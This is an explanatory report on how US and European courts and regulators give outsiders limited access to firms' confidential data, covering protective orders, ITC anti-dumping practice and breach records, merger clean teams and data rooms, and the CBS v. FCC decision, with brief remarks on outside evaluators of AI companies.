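# Confidential access to regulated firms' data for intervenors and outside evaluators

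## Why firms' data are withheld and how outsiders can be given limited access

Confidential access lets people outside a firm examine its secret data on condition that they do not share the data. American courts and regulators have used it for decades in trade disputes, merger cases and arguments over electricity prices, and AI companies now offer versions of it to some of the people who test their models.

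The need for outside access arises whenever a regulator has to judge a firm's claim about itself, such as a manufacturer's claim that its pesticide is safe or a utility's report that its costs have risen. The evidence is in files that competitors would want to read. The regulator gets these files, but the people affected by the decision usually don't, even though some of them know the industry well and have every reason to look for mistakes. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the U.S. Supreme Court left the right amount of disclosure to Congress, but observed that publication can act as a check on the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) decisions and help people judge the risks specific to how they use a product. A lower court had seen no use in publishing such data, since the EPA checks each product and buyers can read the label.

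### Trade secrets and confidential business information

The federal definition of a trade secret, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers almost any business, financial or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. In 2016 Congress changed the second condition to refer to another person who could profit from the information instead of "the public", so the test is what rivals know. Taking a competitor's product apart to see how it works is a proper means, so a secret that anyone can recover that way has little protection. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, facts that an employee has only memorized may also qualify.

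Confidential business information is a wider category that includes sales figures, customer names, inventories and profits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidential business information*, the rule that the U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC) applies, information qualifies if disclosing it would probably cause substantial harm to the firm's competitive position or make it harder for the ITC to get the information it needs for its work. A firm must justify its request for confidentiality, swear that substantially identical information is not publicly available, bracket the confidential parts and supply a second copy that the public can read.

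Firms fight hard at the start to prevent disclosure because it cannot be undone. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, the Supreme Court reasoned that a trade secret's value lies in the competitive advantage of exclusive knowledge, so an owner whose data reach others has lost the property, even if the data remain useful to the owner in other ways.

Publishing firms' data can also hurt customers. In 1993 the Danish antitrust authority decided to collect and publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Average prices of those grades rose 15–20 percent within a year. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found little support for a business upturn or a capacity shortage as explanations. They concluded that the published figures had let the producers compete less hard on price. This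 is a single market with few sellers, but it does mean that publishing everything does not necessarily help consumers.

### The ladder of access

Several arrangements fall between publishing a document and showing it only to the regulator. They can be ranked roughly from the broadest access to the narrowest.

| Rung | Who sees the material | Who enforces the limits | Penalty for a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
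| Full publication | Everyone | Nobody | None |
| Redacted version | Everyone, apart from the removed passages | The court or agency that rules on the redactions | None for readers; the firm may have to release more |
| Non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | Whoever the firm agrees to sign with | The firm, by suing | Damages or an injunction |
| Protective order | People who qualify under the order, often including the opposing party | The court or agency that issued it | Fines, contempt of court, professional discipline |
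| Counsel-only tier | Lawyers and experts, but not their clients | The same court or agency | The same |
| Regulator access only | The regulator's staff | The government | For US federal staff who leak, criminal punishment |

Redaction means removing the confidential passages from a document before others see it. The firm usually proposes the cuts, and readers can't easily judge a cut without knowing what was removed, so someone has to challenge it. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, sued PepsiCo, the public got a heavily redacted complaint. The FTC later dropped the case, and an outsider asked the court to unseal the rest of the complaint. In December 2025 the court granted part of that request and ordered a less-redacted version, according to *FTC v. PepsiCo, Inc* (2025), a case page of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that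 had opposed the unsealing.

An NDA is a contract in which someone promises not to reveal information. The firm that supplied the information enforces the contract, chooses whom to sign with, and has a large say in what the signer may tell others later. This control is a problem when the signer's job is to find fault with the firm. Trade secret law reinforces the contract. Under the U.S. Code, disclosing a trade secret without consent counts as misappropriation if the person disclosing it knew that it came with a duty of secrecy, or knew that their source owed such a duty.

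A protective order is an order of a court or agency that lets certain people see confidential material and penalizes misuse. *Confidential Discovery* (Reagan 2012), a guide for federal judges, explains how these orders work in lawsuits, where each side can demand relevant documents from the other (discovery). The side that wants secrecy must show good cause, meaning a specific and serious injury rather than a vague prediction of harm. In big cases, judges often sign a blanket order that lets each side mark its own documents as confidential in good faith, but if the other side challenges a marking, the side that made it must defend it. A newspaper can ask to intervene and have the order changed, but it can't file a comparable motion against a nondisclosure agreement.

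Confidential documents sometimes leak despite protective orders. Reagan describes litigation against a drug manufacturer in which an expert witness wanted the company's documents to get out. The expert encouraged a lawyer to subpoena them through a marginally related case, then handed them over without giving the manufacturer its chance to object. The lawyer passed them to the press before a court ordered them returned and banned further distribution. More recently, Bloomberg Government's *Tips for Drafting Protective Orders for AI & Discovery* (2026) warned that confidential documents run through publicly accessible AI tools may be impossible to get back, and some judges have urged litigants to cover such tools in their orders.

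A counsel-only tier is for cases where the risk is that the opposing party itself will see the data. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Deere & Co* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois had to decide whether Deere, the tractor maker, could obtain data that three competitors had given the FTC during an investigation of Deere. The competitors called these files their crown jewels. One was an annual report listing the price of every part in a machine. The judge allowed the disclosure, mainly because the FTC had already studied the data and Deere would otherwise have to defend itself without them.

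But only Deere's outside lawyers, not its in-house lawyers, could read the files, along with consultants and experts who agreed in writing to obey the order. Everyone with access had to use the data only for the lawsuit and, with a few exceptions, return or destroy them at the end. The judge added some unusual precautions, including personal calls to the experts and to the chief operating officers of consulting firms to explain that a breach would bring monetary sanctions, referral to a disciplinary body, and civil or criminal contempt. The competitors still feared an accidental leak, but the judge called that speculation and noted that there was no evidence that any lawyer or firm in the case had broken a protective order before.

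Some courts add protections for software. *An International Guide to Patent Case Management for Judges*, published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, describes a default order in Northern California with a special tier for source code. Lawyers and approved experts may inspect the code under strict guidelines, but the owner does not hand over a copy in the usual way. Merger reviews use clean teams and data rooms, which limit what information a reader may take away. Courts sometimes refuse access entirely. In January 2026 a federal court in Texas refused to make OpenAI give its source code to a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI. In a passage quoted by 9to5Mac, the judge did not find the code relevant and thought the demand was out of proportion to the case anyway.

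At the most restrictive level of access, only the regulator can read the material, and even outsiders willing to sign an NDA are excluded. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a trade secret without legal authority. But the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* that the Act does not guarantee firms confidentiality, since an agency may still publish data where the law allows it.

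### The competitive decision-making test

Counsel-only tiers require a decision about which lawyers can safely see the data. US courts rely on *U.S. Steel Corporation v. United States* (1984), in which the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that hears trade and patent cases, reviewed a trial court's refusal to show confidential data to U.S. Steel's in-house lawyers. The trial court accepted that the lawyers had an unblemished record with protective orders and took no part in competitive decisions. But it excluded them because they worked inside the company, might move into other roles there, and could inadvertently disclose something.

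The Federal Circuit ruled that this was a mistake. Some outside lawyers sit on their clients' boards, and people move between companies and law firms, so being in-house is a poor guide to who will leak. The court said judges should look instead at what each lawyer does, and in particular at whether the lawyer is involved in "competitive decision-making". This means advising on or taking part in a client's decisions, such as those about pricing or product design, that the client makes in light of similar information about a competitor. A court may deny access to a lawyer who does this, and the client then has to hire someone else to read the files.

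Courts may refuse even an honest lawyer access to a rival's data, because the main fear is accidental use rather than deliberate leaking. A lawyer who has read a rival's price list cannot forget it when sitting in a pricing meeting. In *In re Deutsche Bank*, a 2010 patent case, the Federal Circuit repeated an older court's remark that it is "very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information once learned". In *Federal Trade Commission v. Sysco Corporation* (2015), the FTC sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to stop two food distributors from merging, and each company asked to let in-house lawyers see confidential evidence from third parties. The judge did not doubt the integrity of Sysco's chief legal officer but refused him access, because he sat on an executive team whose weekly meetings could turn to pricing, and he ran the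 company's acquisitions, which involved evaluating competitors as targets.

Three other lawyers from the two companies' legal teams got access to the material. They had to read it on a secure platform or at their outside lawyers' offices, and anyone who broke the order faced a personal fine of up to $250,000, with no reimbursement from their employer.

The test can also exclude outside lawyers. In *Unimacts Global, LLC v. Ayr Energy Inc* (2026), the Business Court of Texas denied access to an entire Indian law firm that advised one of two rival transformer businesses. One of the firm's lawyers had received attorneys'-eyes-only material by mistake and had discussed it with the client's director of marketing and sales. The judge gave heavy weight to this lapse, to the firm's separate lawsuit in India against one of the rival's principals, and to the trouble a Texas court would have punishing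 anyone there. Little weighed in favor of access, since the client already had capable lawyers in Texas.

Instead of refusing access, a court can restrict what a reader does afterwards. Under an interim order in the Deutsche Bank litigation, one side's lead lawyer could read the other side's technical secrets only by staying out of patent applications in that field until a year after the case ended. The Federal Circuit accepted such bars in principle but wanted judges to look at the work each lawyer does. The risk is high if a lawyer decides what a new patent should claim and low if the lawyer only files routine paperwork.

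Judge Nichols, dissenting in the steel case, expected lawyer-by-lawyer inquiries to make litigation longer and more expensive. His prediction has held up fairly well, since the Texas court needed briefs, sworn declarations from four lawyers and a hearing to decide who could read some documents. Nichols suggested that a neutral expert acceptable to both sides might examine the secret files and tell the court what they revealed without disclosing the secrets.

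### Intervenors and outside evaluators

An intervenor is a person or group, other than the firm and the regulator (or, in a private lawsuit, the original parties), that a court or agency admits as a party to a proceeding. Intervenors have the right to file motions and object to others' proposals, and a judge or official has to rule on their objections. Deere's three competitors were intervenors, but only to protect their data. Two food companies were also intervenors in the Sysco case, and one of them persuaded the judge to require the secure platform. These intervenors all wanted more secrecy, unlike the one in the PepsiCo case, which wanted less.

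An outside evaluator is an independent person or organization that tests a company's products or checks its claims. Evaluators usually have no proceeding to join. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, a technology policy agency in the US Commerce Department, noted that researchers can probe a public AI system without special access, but a full assessment will often require the company's cooperation. A researcher checking for discrimination may need only the system's inputs and outputs, while one studying what a thief could do with a stolen model may need the model itself.

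NTIA warned that researchers may face claims for breach of contract or copyright infringement, that companies may lose trade secrets or weaken their controls against misuse, and that personal data may reach people who should not have it. It concluded that researchers need vetting before they see sensitive components. Legislation can create a right of access, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for research on very large online platforms. Without such a law, evaluators get only the access a company agrees to by contract, even if they are among the embedded evaluators who now work inside some AI companies. An intervenor who is denied a document can ask a judge for it, but these evaluators can only complain or withdraw, and the NDA may forbid them to complain in public.

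A firm that announces it has opened its files may still restrict who gets in, what they see, and what they may publish. Access can be generous in one of these respects and very strict in another. Deere's outside lawyers can read the price of every wing nut but can't tell anyone outside the case. Sysco's chief legal officer could not read the confidential evidence, but he received redacted copies of the court papers and could advise on strategy. Limits on publishing do less damage in a lawsuit, because the judge can read the confidential evidence before ruling. They are a bigger problem for an outside evaluator, who may have no judge or regulator to report to.

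## Protective orders in US anti-dumping cases

Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than it sells for at home, or for less than it costs to make. American producers who suspect foreign rivals of dumping can ask the government for an extra import duty, and two agencies then investigate. The Commerce Department calculates how far below fair value the goods sold, and the International Trade Commission (ITC) decides whether they injured the American industry. Both agencies work largely from companies' private prices, costs and profits. Lawyers on each side can read the other side's figures under an administrative protective order (APO), which an agency issues instead of a court.

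### Why rivals' lawyers see the figures

Suppose a foreign mill sells steel pipe for $1,000 a ton at home and $800 in the United States. The $200 gap is 25 percent of the American price, and that percentage sets the duty. If the mill persuades the Commerce Department that $50 of the home price was a delivery charge, the duty drops to just under 19 percent. American mills know what it costs to move pipe and might well dispute the $50, but they can do so only if someone on their side can see the figure.

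At the ITC, American producers are the ones who hand over confidential data, on their profits and investments, to show that imports have hurt them. The exporters' lawyers want that data so they can argue that the industry is healthy or that something else caused the damage. In 2021, four pipe makers and the steelworkers' union sought duties on oil-well pipe from Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Korea. The ITC found injury in November 2022, according to its Federal Register notice (2022).

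The U.S. Code provides that both agencies "shall make all business proprietary information" they obtain available to the parties under a protective order. (Business proprietary information is the trade agencies' name for confidential business information.) The exceptions are privileged material, classified material, and specific types of information that there is a "clear and compelling need" to withhold. The U.S. Code's *Access to information* also requires a firm that submits secret figures to supply a public summary or explain why it can't. The firm must either agree to release the figures under a protective order or state that they are of a type that should not be released.

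The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 amended the access provision, four years after the steel case that produced the competitive decision-making test. Commerce resisted at first. In the dispute behind *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp*, it refused to give American pipe producers the verification exhibits, which are the company records its officials collect when they check a foreign producer's answers. It refused partly because the 1988 Act did not mention such exhibits. But in *Bethlehem Steel Corp. v. United States*, the Court of International Trade, which reviews both agencies' decisions, heard the same kind of request in July 1989 and granted it. The judge saw no clear and compelling need to withhold the exhibits, and nobody disputed that the protective order was adequate.

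The ITC has rarely granted this exception, because secret formulas and similar information seldom come up in disputes about prices.

### An application, step by step

Each agency issues its own orders under the statute. The U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC) describes its procedure in a handbook for lawyers, *An Introduction to Administrative Protective Order Practice in Import Injury Investigations* (2022). The ITC revised its application form in July 2024 and later amended some of its procedural rules (U.S. International Trade Commission, 2025).

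Individuals, not firms, get access to the data, so each lawyer in an office who wants to see it has to apply. A lawyer who has access can't discuss the data with a colleague who doesn't. Consultants and experts can apply if they work under a lawyer in the case or appear regularly before the ITC. A company with no lawyer can put forward its own representative.

All of these people must represent an "interested party", which can be a foreign producer, a foreign government, an importer, an American producer, a union or a trade association. A manufacturer that buys the product from an importer does not qualify, even though the duty may raise its costs.

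The ITC denies access to anyone involved in competitive decision-making for a party. In-house lawyers have to describe their jobs, list their financial holdings in the company and state whether they help set its prices. In 1991, in a case brought by the electronics maker Matsushita, the Federal Circuit ruled that the agency can't reject them merely for being corporate officers. Lawyers must also belong to an American bar, since the ITC wants to admit only people it can punish. A foreign lawyer can get access as a consultant supervised by an American lawyer.

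The first applicant for each party usually has seven days from the official notice of the investigation to apply, and colleagues can join later. Applicants swear that they are eligible and sign a standard form, which they may not retype or alter. The U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC)'s *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* (2024) lists the current form's promises. Signers may share the data only with ITC staff, the firm that supplied the data and other approved people, and may use the data only in that investigation and any review of it. They must lock the files away when not using them and keep the data off any shared drive or cloud folder that unapproved people can open. They must also promptly report possible breaches and disclose any related disputes in which they represent a party. Secretaries and paralegals sign a separate form, and the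 lawyer is responsible for their mistakes.

The ITC usually replies to applications within three business days. It then puts the approved applicants on a list, and the parties send their confidential submissions straight to the lead applicant on each side. The lead applicant can also get confidential ITC reports and the questionnaire answers of companies that never joined the case.

A lawyer who cites a rival's costs in a brief must put brackets around every confidential figure. The confidential version is due at the ITC's deadline, with a warning on each page that the bracketing will not be final for one business day. During that day the lawyer can correct the brackets but may not change anything else, even a typo, without permission. Other people who receive the brief must not pass on anything in it until the brackets are final. The public version, with everything in brackets deleted, is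 due by the end of the same day. The ITC introduced this window because lawyers rushing to meet a deadline were leaving confidential information in their public filings.

The lawyer's client gets only the public version. The ITC will generally publish a total that combines figures from three or more companies, unless one company accounts for more than 75 percent of it or two together account for more than 90 percent.

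Signers normally have 60 days after the investigation ends to return or destroy the data, though they can keep them longer if someone challenges the decision in court. Each person must sign their own certificate, rather than rely on one for the whole firm, stating that the data are gone and that, to the best of their knowledge, no unauthorized person received them.

### The breach record

Since 1991, the U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC) has published summaries of its investigations into protective order breaches, usually without naming anyone. The fiscal 2024 summary covers four investigations, three from anti-dumping or subsidy cases and one from a case under section 337, the law on unfair import practices such as patent infringement. The numbers for the previous two years come from the 2022 Federal Register notice and the ITC's *Summary of Commission Practice* for fiscal 2023.

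| Fiscal year | Breach investigations completed | Anti-dumping or subsidy | Section 337 | Ended with a private reprimand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 2023 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2024 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The ITC found a breach in all 23 investigations, and in each one the data were exposed to people who had no right to them. In seven, it found that these people had viewed the data, and in twelve it presumed that they had. In the other four it recorded only an exposure, although one of those involved a slide shown on a large screen at a public hearing.

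Six of the eight anti-dumping and subsidy breaches were clerical errors in which a firm left confidential information in a public filing. One firm routinely hid confidential text by turning it white, converting the document to a PDF and stripping out the hidden information, but once the text was still recoverable. At another firm, an employee attached a confidential brief from one investigation to a public brief in another. In the remaining two cases, an economist read files for about two weeks before the ITC had approved the application, and the consultant with the slide had already shown it at two meetings.

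The ITC can ban anyone who breaches a protective order from practicing before it for up to seven years, along with that person's partners, employer and employees. It can also refer the matter to federal prosecutors or a professional ethics panel, strike the offender's briefs from the record, or publish information that the offender's side submitted. The sanctions for ordinary investigations do not include fines. When a panel under the North American trade agreements reviews a decision, however, the Code of Federal Regulations allows fines of up to $100,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

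The three summaries include no bans, public reprimands or referrals. In 22 of the 23 cases, at least one person or firm received a private letter of reprimand. The economist's case ended in warning letters, which the ITC does not count as sanctions. The ITC removes a private reprimand from the recipient's record after two years if there is no further trouble.

### One breach from discovery to sanction

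In one case in the 2024 summary, two law firms filed a joint public brief in the Court of International Trade. A footnote contained confidential figures that neither firm had marked or removed. The brief was publicly available until the next day, when one firm noticed the mistake and told the other, which asked the court to remove the brief.

The first firm then filed a corrected version. This time it had identified the figures as secret, but its redaction only hid them, so a reader could recover them electronically. The new version stayed up for six days. One of the two firms also sent it to five employees of its client, whom an APO is supposed to keep from seeing the data. The second firm again noticed the problem, and the first told the court.

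When the ITC learns of a possible breach, its Secretary opens a file and the agency notifies the people involved, who can submit sworn accounts of what happened. They can choose to have the ITC decide on the breach and the penalty together, or to argue about the penalty only after the ITC has found a breach. The second option was the traditional procedure, but people who had reported themselves often made the same arguments twice under it.

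In this case the ITC held both firms responsible for the footnote and the first firm alone for the failed redaction. It noted in the lawyers' favor that both breaches were accidental, that one of the firms had found them, that the lawyers had adopted new procedures, and that neither had broken an APO in the previous two years. Against them, it presumed that outsiders had viewed the figures and noted that the first firm had ignored its own procedures the second time. One lawyer at the first firm received a private reprimand. A lawyer at the second firm, who had worked on the brief and could have caught the footnote, received a warning letter.

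### What makes the system hold

Fear of formal sanctions probably doesn't fully explain lawyers' care, since a private letter is a mild penalty for showing a competitor's figures to a client's employees. Trade lawyers appear before the same agency year after year and need access to new data in each case. Even a warning letter counts against them if they commit another breach. A ban that covered their partners would threaten the firm's whole trade practice, which gives colleagues a reason to watch one another. However, it is unclear from the recent record how readily the ITC would impose such a ban.

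The companies that supply the data must also trust the protective order system. The congressional report on the 1988 Act, which the ITC quotes in its summaries, tied enforcement to private parties' "confidence that there are effective sanctions against violation". The law review article *Legal Underpinnings* (Okun 2025) similarly argues that the lawyers depend on companies' confidence in the system.

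Opposing parties and their lawyers often detect breaches. Of the eight anti-dumping and subsidy breaches, ITC staff were the first to notice two, and another party or its lawyers were the first to notice three. In one of these, a firm had used its extra day to bracket two more tables as confidential, then prepared the public version from the old draft. Another law firm pointed out the mistake about two hours later. Lawyers have a strong incentive to check an opponent's public brief for their own client's secrets, and the ITC doesn't have to pay them to do it.

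This kind of policing works much less well for leaks that never appear in a document. None of the 23 cases involved someone who deliberately gave a rival's prices to a client. Such leaks may almost never happen, or they may go undetected because a conversation leaves no public filing for an opponent to check. The summaries omit the number of people who had access, so a breach rate can't be calculated from them. They also omit breaches of Commerce's orders.

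Some documented leaks went unnoticed for a long time. In a section 337 case, a firm posted 79 exhibits with secret data on the public record and did not find out for about 15 months. Another firm confirmed that it had destroyed leftover files, then found more in a misnamed folder about five years later. The ITC also has little power over people who receive leaked data without having signed anything. After one anti-dumping breach, two recipients of a brief never answered the lawyers' requests to destroy it.

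### What the clients and the public miss

The ban on sharing data with clients causes problems even when everyone obeys it. A plant manager might see at once that a rival's reported energy cost is implausible, but the lawyer can't show the manager the number. Outside economists and technical consultants can supply some of the missing expertise for companies that can afford them. The client also has to accept the lawyer's advice on whether to appeal without seeing the figures behind it.

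The public sees even less, and agencies sometimes remove more than they need to. In *OCP S.A. v. United States* (2025), the Court of International Trade looked into an ITC decision on fertilizer imports after press reports described the decision as heavily redacted. The court found numerous redactions and questioned the secrecy of information that already appeared to be public.

In another case, Judge Stephen Vaden of the same court refused to retract a published opinion and treat allegedly proprietary information in it as confidential. The government appealed, and the Customs and International Trade Bar Association (2025) filed a brief supporting the government. Trade lawyers have good reason to defend confidentiality, since their access depends on companies' trust. They can also read the full record under an APO, however much the public version omits.

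## Merger reviews: clean teams, data rooms and CBS v. FCC

An American steel producer can leave a rival's figures to its lawyer, who needs them only to argue the case. When companies plan to merge, their managers need information about the other business to decide what it is worth and how to run the two together. Much of that information is in prices, contracts and customer lists that competitors should not show each other.

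Two merging companies are still competitors until the deal closes, and antitrust law treats them as competitors. Clearance can take a year or more, and regulators may then block the merger or the companies may abandon it. If they have already swapped price lists, each will compete knowing what the other charges, and customers may pay more as a result. The United States and the European Union also make companies wait for clearance before one takes control of the other. Lawyers call a breach of either rule gun-jumping.

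### Clean teams

A clean team is a small group, kept out of business decisions, that studies the other merging company's sensitive data and reports only filtered results. Most members are outside lawyers and consultants, but teams sometimes include retired staff and employees whose jobs don't involve pricing, sales or purchasing. The companies sign a contract that names the members and sets out what they may read and report.

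Suppose two paint makers want to know how much they would save by buying pigment together. The clean team compares their supply contracts line by line. It may tell management that joint buying would save $30 million to $40 million a year, but not which supplier gives the other company a discount. A lawyer normally checks each report before managers see it, since a total based on one or two contracts can reveal an individual price.

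Clean-team members still know what they read if the deal collapses, so their contracts usually bar them from pricing, sales and marketing jobs for competing products, often for six months to two years. No statute sets the period. A consultant can accept this fairly easily (some evaluators of AI companies are similarly barred from working for two of them at once), but a sales director would have to give up the job.

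Clean teams work without a government observer. Companies have reason to respect a team's limits because each wants its own data protected if the deal fails, but they also risk a fine. In April 2018 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million for gun-jumping. Altice, which already owned two smaller Portuguese operators, had agreed in December 2014 to buy PT Portugal. Before the Commission cleared the purchase, Altice told PT Portugal how to run a marketing campaign. It also requested and received detailed commercial information without a confidentiality agreement limiting who could read it.

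The purchase contract also gave Altice a veto over some of PT Portugal's ordinary business decisions. The fine covered all of this conduct, so we can't infer from it how large a fine for careless data handling alone would be. The EU courts later reduced the fine slightly but upheld most of the decision.

### Data rooms and confidentiality rings

Competition authorities have a similar problem with their own files. The European Commission may oppose a merger partly because of figures it got from rivals and customers. The merging companies have a right to answer the case against them, but the Commission can't simply hand them their competitors' sales data.

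The Commission can set up a data room instead, either in its own offices or online. The companies' outside lawyers and economists sign confidentiality undertakings and examine the data there for a limited time, often a few days. In a physical room, they leave their phones outside and work on computers with no internet connection. The computers have statistical software, so the economists can rerun the Commission's calculations, look for errors and try different assumptions. If the Commission predicts that prices will rise by 5 percent, the economists might find that the estimate drops to 1 percent without one unusual city.

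The data stay in the room. The advisers write up their findings, and officials check the report for business secrets before the client can see it. They may well allow a table of statistical results but would not allow a rival's sales to a named customer.

The EU courts have enforced the right to check such calculations. In 2013 the Commission stopped the American delivery company UPS from buying its Dutch rival TNT, relying partly on a statistical model of prices. It had changed the model after its last discussions with UPS and never showed UPS the final version. The General Court annulled the decision for that reason in 2017, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2019, by which time FedEx had bought TNT.

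In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also uses confidentiality rings. A ring is a named group of advisers, usually from outside the company, who receive confidential files and promise in writing not to share them with their clients. Advisers can search long documents in their own offices and discuss them with others in the ring, which is hard to do in a supervised room, but this means more copies of the files are held in more places. The CMA can still require a data room for large datasets. Misusing the confidential information can be a crime.

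These arrangements mostly serve the companies that want to merge. A rival or consumer group that opposes a deal can send the European Commission its comments, but it has no comparable right to examine the file. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecoms, lets opponents' lawyers and consultants read confidential material. A group of television companies sued the FCC over this in 2014.

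### The programming contracts

Under US law, a cable merger needs the FCC's approval as well as antitrust clearance. The FCC must find that the merger serves the public interest, which is a broader test than whether it harms competition. The Justice Department reviews the merger confidentially, while the FCC opens a public docket in which anyone can argue for or against it.

FCC staff used to read the companies' files at the antitrust agency, pick out the most relevant documents and tell the companies to submit only those, according to *CBS Corp. v. FCC* (Harold 2015). Outsiders could then read this smaller set under a protective order. Harold is a communications lawyer and former deputy chief of the FCC's Media Bureau, which handles these mergers.

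The FCC changed its approach in 2014, when it reviewed two very large mergers. Comcast wanted to combine with Time Warner Cable, in a transaction that also involved Charter, and AT&T wanted to buy the satellite broadcaster DirecTV. The FCC told the companies to submit hundreds of thousands of documents directly, including contracts with programmers (the companies that own television channels) and records of the negotiations.

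Judge Tatel (2015), in *CBS Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, used the sports channel ESPN to explain why the FCC wanted these contracts. DirecTV and AT&T each had to agree a price with ESPN's owner, Disney, to carry the channel. Comparing the two prices gives the FCC a better idea of how a combined company would bargain.

According to the FCC's *Order on Reconsideration* (2014), AT&T argued that a larger company would pay less for programming and could pass on the benefit to customers. Opponents replied that the mergers would give AT&T and Comcast too much power over programmers and let them restrict how rivals distributed shows. The programming contracts were probably the best available evidence on both claims, since they showed what terms distributors of different sizes had obtained from the same programmers.

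CBS, Disney, Viacom and several other programmers accepted that the FCC should read the contracts but objected to anyone else reading them. AT&T had chosen to seek a merger and could expect to disclose some of its business. Disney had not, but disclosing its contract with AT&T would expose its business too. If Fox learned what Disney charged for ESPN, it could price its own sports channel accordingly.

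The FCC allowed only outside lawyers and consultants who took no part in competitive decision-making to apply to see the contracts, which excluded Fox's executives. But the programmers complained that some of the applicants negotiated programming deals or worked closely with people who did. They also worried about the number of contracts because, as Harold explained, someone who analyzed them all, especially by computer, could learn about industry-wide trends as well as the terms of particular deals.

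### Who could read them, and how soon

The FCC's first protective orders, from the spring of 2014, let only the merging companies object to a person seeing confidential material. After the programmers complained, the Media Bureau issued stricter orders in October that let programmers object too. The new orders also extended the ban on access by people involved in competitive decision-making to those who advised the programmers' competitors. Readers could view the contracts only at the offices of a merging company's representatives or on a secure online platform, and they could not print, copy or send them. If a programmer objected to a reader, that person had to wait until the FCC and, if necessary, a court had ruled.

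The programmers then objected to every applicant. They wanted the FCC to read the contracts alone, or at the Justice Department, and release only the relevant ones after removing names and other sensitive details.

Most other participants opposed this. DISH, a satellite broadcaster with concerns about the Comcast deal, argued that it would make meaningful analysis impossible. The merging companies also defended the protective orders, mainly because they wanted a quick decision. AT&T told the FCC that it knew of no case in 20 years in which an outsider had misused its confidential information under such an order. That is encouraging, but AT&T wanted a faster review and might not have noticed misuse. The programmers pointed to a confidential document that had been released by accident in the FCC process and was still on the internet.

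On November 4 the Media Bureau shortened the wait, letting readers get the contracts five business days after it rejected an objection, even if the full Commission and the courts had not yet considered the objection. The Commission upheld the change six days later. The programmers sued, and on November 21 the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended access to the contracts.

Outsiders could still read other confidential files while the court considered the case. The FCC's Media Bureau cleared 22 more people to do so in its *Order* (2014) of December 3. All were lawyers, consultants or their staff working for Netflix, DISH or a trade association of smaller cable companies. The programmers had objected to DISH's whole team because DISH had twice been faulted for its handling of evidence or confidentiality claims. The Bureau replied that a protective order binds the individual who signs it, and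 it refused to exclude a lawyer for something the client may have done in another case.

### Why the programmers won

Comcast abandoned its merger in April 2015. On May 8 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the programmers in the remaining case and vacated the FCC's order.

The FCC's rules gave officials the legal authority they need under the Trade Secrets Act, but only after a "persuasive showing" of the reasons for disclosure. The agency had explained this phrase in a 1998 policy statement, from which Tatel drew three requirements. Disclosure had to serve the public interest, its benefits had to outweigh its harms, and the information had to be a "necessary link in a chain of evidence" that would resolve an issue before the FCC.

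The court thought the FCC had easily shown a public benefit, since outsiders might see something in the contracts that the agency's staff had missed. It also considered the risks minimal, given the limits on who could read the contracts and what they could do with them. In *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly on D.C. Circuit's Decision*, Commissioner O'Rielly (2015) welcomed the result but disagreed with the court on both points.

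The FCC lost on whether the contracts were necessary to its merger reviews. The Media Bureau had called them highly relevant and even central, but Tatel, citing a dictionary, held that "necessary" means absolutely needed. Almost any business document is relevant to a merger between two companies in the same industry. If relevance were enough, the FCC could routinely disclose trade secrets to outsiders, although Congress and the agency's own rules had made secrecy the default. The Bureau had also quoted the first part of the key paragraph in the 1998 policy but omitted the sentence about necessity.

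The court relied on *Qwest v. FCC*, a 2000 precedent. In that case, the FCC wanted to release a phone company's raw audit data so that outsiders could comment on the agency's auditing methods. The D.C. Circuit blocked the release because outsiders might be able to judge the methods from hypothetical examples or combined figures. Qwest had not proposed a workable alternative, but the court held that the FCC had to rule such alternatives out. Tatel applied the same reasoning to the programming contracts because, for all the court knew, a less revealing version of them would have been enough.

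The policy was ambiguous about whether the confidential information itself had to be necessary, or outsiders' comments on it. Tatel read it the first way. He added that the FCC would have lost on the other reading too, because it had never explained why every qualifying person who might file a comment needed to see the contracts. Their willingness to sign a protective order did not show that they needed to see them.

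The court also rejected the five-day rule. Until November 2014 the FCC had always let companies appeal to the full Commission and then to court before it disclosed their secrets, and it had barely explained the change. The FCC complained that the programmers had abused the process by challenging all 266 requests for access. Tatel pointed out that some 230 of these challenges were general objections to opening the contracts, which nobody had yet ruled on. The objections had not stopped the FCC's own review either, since its staff could read everything in the meantime.

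The court based its decision largely on the FCC's own rules. It told the agency that it could clarify or amend those rules, and could even reconsider whether necessity should be the standard.

### Can outsiders show that they need what they haven't seen?

Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that takes part in FCC proceedings, noted on the day of the ruling that it is hard to show a document is a necessary link in a chain of evidence before you have read it. The group also thought the court had misunderstood the role of a merger's opponents. People who formally petition against a merger are parties to a case the FCC decides, so they need the evidence to argue their side, as litigants do, and not just to advise the agency.

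The court had partly avoided the problem of proving need in advance. The FCC had decided on its own initiative to open the contracts, so it had to show that they were necessary, and its staff could read them. Outsiders could have helped show this too. AT&T had said publicly that the merger would cut its programming costs, and nobody could check that claim properly without knowing what AT&T and DirecTV were paying. A lawyer for DISH could argue this without having seen any of the contracts. So outsiders can sometimes show that they need a category of information, even if they can't identify the document or clause that matters.

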